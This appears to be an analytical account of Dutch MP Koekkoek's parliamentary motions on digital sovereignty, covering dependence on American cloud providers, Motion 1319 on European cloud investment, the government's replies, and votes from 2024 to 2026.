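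Her argument combined two risks, the first being that the American government could obtain European data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from an American provider even if the provider stores it abroad, so using an Amazon data centre in the Netherlands does not put the data out of reach. In *Motie van het lid Koekkoek* (2025), the motion she filed during the debate, she wrote that this law can give the American government access to the data of European citizens, companies and governments. That is correct, but the authorities still need a warrant or another legal order. Customers can also protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the key, although this works less well for e-mail and office software, where the provider usually has to process the text.

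The second risk is that a president could restrict access to the service itself, which encryption does not prevent. Six Dijkstra asked what would happen if the Dutch government lost its American cloud services that day. State secretary Szabó said that the whole country would feel it, that office software would be missing, and that people might be unable to file their tax returns.

Valize of the PVV was the only member who challenged Koekkoek directly. He said that the Supreme Court could overturn Trump's decrees, which should remove much of her concern. She replied that she was glad American courts could do this, but worried about a president who made it necessary. She said that digital dependence was already a means of blackmail against Europe, a remark quoted by the trade site Computable. Her example was the American vice president's threat that the United States would leave NATO if Europe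 moderated Twitter.

Valize also overlooks how long a court case can take, since a tax authority without working software can't wait months for a ruling. But Koekkoek's examples were threats and possibilities, and none showed the United States cutting off an allied government's cloud services. She therefore argued more from how bad a cutoff would be than from evidence that it was likely.

She concluded that Europe should pay for its own alternatives and that the Netherlands should lead. She said that moving to an American provider without a clear plan for European ones was a strategic mistake. She asked which systems could already move to European providers, and whether Szabó would delay moving the rest until the alternatives were ready. She also returned to her earlier motion on a digital embassy, a data centre in a friendly country where a state keeps its data under its own control. Szabó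 promised first findings before the summer.

### Quality, cost and open markets

Dirk Beljaarts, the minister of economic affairs, said he would have preferred a Dutch or European provider for SIDN. But a quick market survey had found none that fully met SIDN's requirements. The intelligence service AIVD had warned of national security risks, so the government allowed SIDN to move only a small part of the system, under strict conditions.

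Koekkoek had argued that European providers did not need to match the hyperscalers, and that Europe could develop alternatives that fitted its own rules. This is persuasive for e-mail and storage, where many organisations use only some of what Microsoft sells. It is less persuasive for a customer like SIDN, which needs a provider that meets all its technical requirements. Kathmann made a better argument in that case when she said that nobody had asked individual suppliers whether they could build what SIDN needed.

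Koekkoek asked how the government had weighed the risk to digital autonomy against the savings from SIDN's move to Amazon. Beljaarts said SIDN chose to move because its existing system was hard to maintain and it struggled to find people who could keep the system running, not to save money.

Her point about cost was stronger for the government as a whole. She told Szabó that cost efficiency often takes priority over security, and asked how he would get public bodies to follow his new cloud policy. He asked her to wait for the policy, which he expected to publish shortly after the summer recess. The Court of Audit had already found that public bodies often used cloud services without assessing the risks, and Szabó called its figures completely unacceptable. But Koekkoek didn't say what European alternatives would cost, which made them difficult to compare with the American services.

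Szabó's main objection was that the EU's trade agreements and the Government Procurement Agreement, an international treaty on public contracts, did not allow the government to reserve contracts for European companies. He added that excluding whole countries would undermine Dutch efforts to get fair access to markets abroad.

Koekkoek did not respond to this in the debate, but she co-signed a motion that suggested a way to avoid the problem. In it, Van der Werf of D66 asked the government to put European companies first in tenders for vital IT services by setting sovereignty requirements for the storage of sensitive data. A rule about who can access the data is formally different from a rule against American bidders, though it could exclude many of the same companies. Szabó repeated his legal objection and advised against the motion. He also advised against a motion that Koekkoek had co-signed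 with Six Dijkstra, who wrote that the continuity of the digital government should not depend directly on American companies. The House adopted both motions.

Buijsse of the VVD told Six Dijkstra that excluding America was not a goal in itself, and that the government should judge the risk for each kind of data. Valize thought the government should use the best provider, which was sometimes American, and said he would consider alternatives once they existed. Van der Werf replied that they would never appear if nobody invested in them. This is the best reason for the public investment Koekkoek wanted, although it doesn't show how much would be enough.

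### Motion no. 1319

Koekkoek's own motion that evening, no. 1319, asked the government to argue in the EU for faster investment in European cloud alternatives and digital infrastructure, making the fullest possible use of European budgets and investment funds. It also asked the government to find out what additional national money could be made available for European cloud services, but did not ask it to spend anything.

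She then started reading the same motion again by mistake, couldn't find her second one and apologised. Beljaarts later asked what the second motion was. It was a request to do everything possible to attract technology workers from the United States, and he said he would have had no objection. He left motion no. 1319 to the judgement of the House, which is how a minister signals that a motion is acceptable.

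The House adopted the motion on 18 March. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Migraties van overheids-ICT naar het buitenland* (2025), the SP, GroenLinks-PvdA, the Party for the Animals, DENK, Volt, D66, NSC, the ChristenUnie, the CDA and BBB voted for it. Together they had won 82 of the 150 seats in 2023. The VVD, SGP, JA21 and FVD voted against, as did Beljaarts's own party, the PVV, although he had accepted the motion.

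The same day, the VVD, SGP and FVD voted for Kathmann's motion requesting a government cloud under fully Dutch management. They evidently didn't oppose every public alternative to the American providers, and probably objected to the European investment in Koekkoek's motion.

Two months later, civil servants at the ministry of economic affairs drafted a reply for Beljaarts to sign. Their covering memo of 20 May, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Beantwoording motie lid Koekkoek over Europese cloud-alternatieven* (2025), reported that the Netherlands had joined the working groups preparing new Important Projects of Common European Interest, certain large projects that the EU lets member states subsidise jointly. The new projects were on AI and on edge computing, which processes data close to where people use it. A claim for Dutch subsidies for them had failed in the first round of budget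 decisions, and no additional national money was available after the spring budget.

Beljaarts replied on 23 May in *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He agreed with Koekkoek that dependence on a few large non-European providers created risks for competition, autonomy and resilience. He cited KPMG, which had found that good European cloud services already existed but were less integrated, so customers had to do more themselves. Investment could help European providers broaden and connect their services, and he thought it should come from the private sector first.

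On her first request, he said the government was already arguing for investment in Europe. He mentioned a joint ministerial declaration of 27 March, a Dutch paper on the EU's planned Digital Networks Act, and talks about its coming Cloud and AI Development Act. The motion is unlikely to have prompted the declaration, which came only nine days after the vote. Beljaarts had also supported more European investment in January, two months before Koekkoek filed her motion.

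He answered the second request by saying there was no new money. The new joint projects were the main way to put additional national funds into European cloud services, and the Netherlands would stay out of them. Ten other countries, led by Germany, were taking part. Dutch companies and research institutes could not join without a contribution from their own government, so they would miss out on subsidies their European competitors received. Existing projects continued, including an earlier one in which member states and companies were investing a total of 4 billion euros.

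The motion therefore changed very little. Beljaarts wrote that his letter carried it out, which was formally correct because she had asked only which funds could be made available, and the answer was none. The motion did lead him to state publicly how staying out would hurt Dutch companies, ten days before the House was due to debate the cloud again. A motion asking for a contribution to the joint projects would have been harder to satisfy with a letter, but it would also have been less likely to pass.

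### Her other motions on digital autonomy

A few months earlier, in *Motie van het lid Koekkoek* (2024), filed on 11 November, Koekkoek had asked the cabinet to show how much it spent each year on products and services from large non-European technology companies, and how much of this it could free up for European alternatives. Szabó left the decision on the motion to the House. In a letter of 21 November, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties acknowledged that there was no central overview of this spending. Szabó wanted a more precise question before starting on one. He also argued that digital dependence is not always a problem, because an open economy had helped make the Netherlands prosperous and its companies innovative.

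In March 2025 he still had no overview. He told Kathmann that there were more than 2,000 public bodies and that some of them did not have the information themselves. Without that overview, the House could not tell how much money a switch to European providers might free up.

On 2 June 2025 the House debated *Wolken aan de horizon* ("Clouds on the horizon"), a policy paper by Six Dijkstra and Kathmann about the government's use of the cloud. Koekkoek filed two motions. In the first, *Motie van het lid Koekkoek* (2025), she said that companies building European alternatives to American cloud and AI services often did not count as innovative and so missed out on innovation funding. She asked the government to recognise innovation that strengthens digital sovereignty as a separate category and give it priority. Such companies presumably struggle to qualify because a European version of an existing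 American service may be useful without being technically new. Giving such services priority could leave less money for research that is new, unless the total budget grows.

The second *Motie van het lid Koekkoek* (2025) asked the government to encourage European digital innovation, partly through EuroStack, an initiative to build European alternatives across the layers of digital infrastructure, well beyond cloud storage. Beljaarts had written in May that he was following EuroStack with interest. Koekkoek wanted active support, but again did not specify an amount.

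The House adopted both motions on 10 June (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Initiatiefnota van de leden Six Dijkstra en Kathmann*, 2025). Only the VVD and FVD voted against the motion on innovation. The PVV also voted against the one on EuroStack, along with those two parties. The cabinet had already fallen, so both requests went to a caretaker government.

Her last two motions on digital policy failed. On 29 September 2025, in a debate on the government's digitalisation strategy, she asked the government to distinguish digital resilience from digital autonomy, which the strategy had combined in one objective. Resilience is the ability to withstand attacks and breakdowns. The two can conflict, because a large American provider may offer more resilience than a small European one while making the government less autonomous. In the other motion, she and Kathmann called for a European ban on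 anonymous donations through social media platforms.

The House rejected both motions on 2 October, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie* (2025). The parties that supported the motion distinguishing resilience from autonomy had won 74 seats in 2023, just short of a majority. The CDA and BBB, which had voted for her three successful motions that year, opposed both.

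### Developments in 2026

By March 2026, the new government had a state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, Aerdts (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg*, 2026). The issue had also become more concrete because the American company Kyndryl wanted to buy Solvinity, the Dutch cloud company that hosts DigiD, the login people use for government services.

The House voted on many motions about the takeover on 3 March. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Verkoop cloudbedrijf dat DigiD en MijnOverheid host*, every party except JA21 supported a motion against allowing the takeover while it still posed any risk to digital sovereignty. The House also asked for a rule of "European, unless" in tenders for critical digital infrastructure. The VVD, PVV and SGP voted for this, although a year earlier all three had opposed Van der Werf's motion to put European companies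 first.

The House backed Dassen's proposals for purchase guarantees for European suppliers and for a plan to switch parliament to European digital services. Guarantees could help with the problem Van der Werf had described, since a supplier can invest more safely if it knows the government will buy. The House rejected Dassen's proposal for an emergency law against passing on Europeans' sensitive data.

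Another successful motion noted that the government did not routinely check which digital services were already available in Europe. It asked for such a check before every tender for critical digital infrastructure. Koekkoek had asked a year earlier which government systems could already move to European providers.
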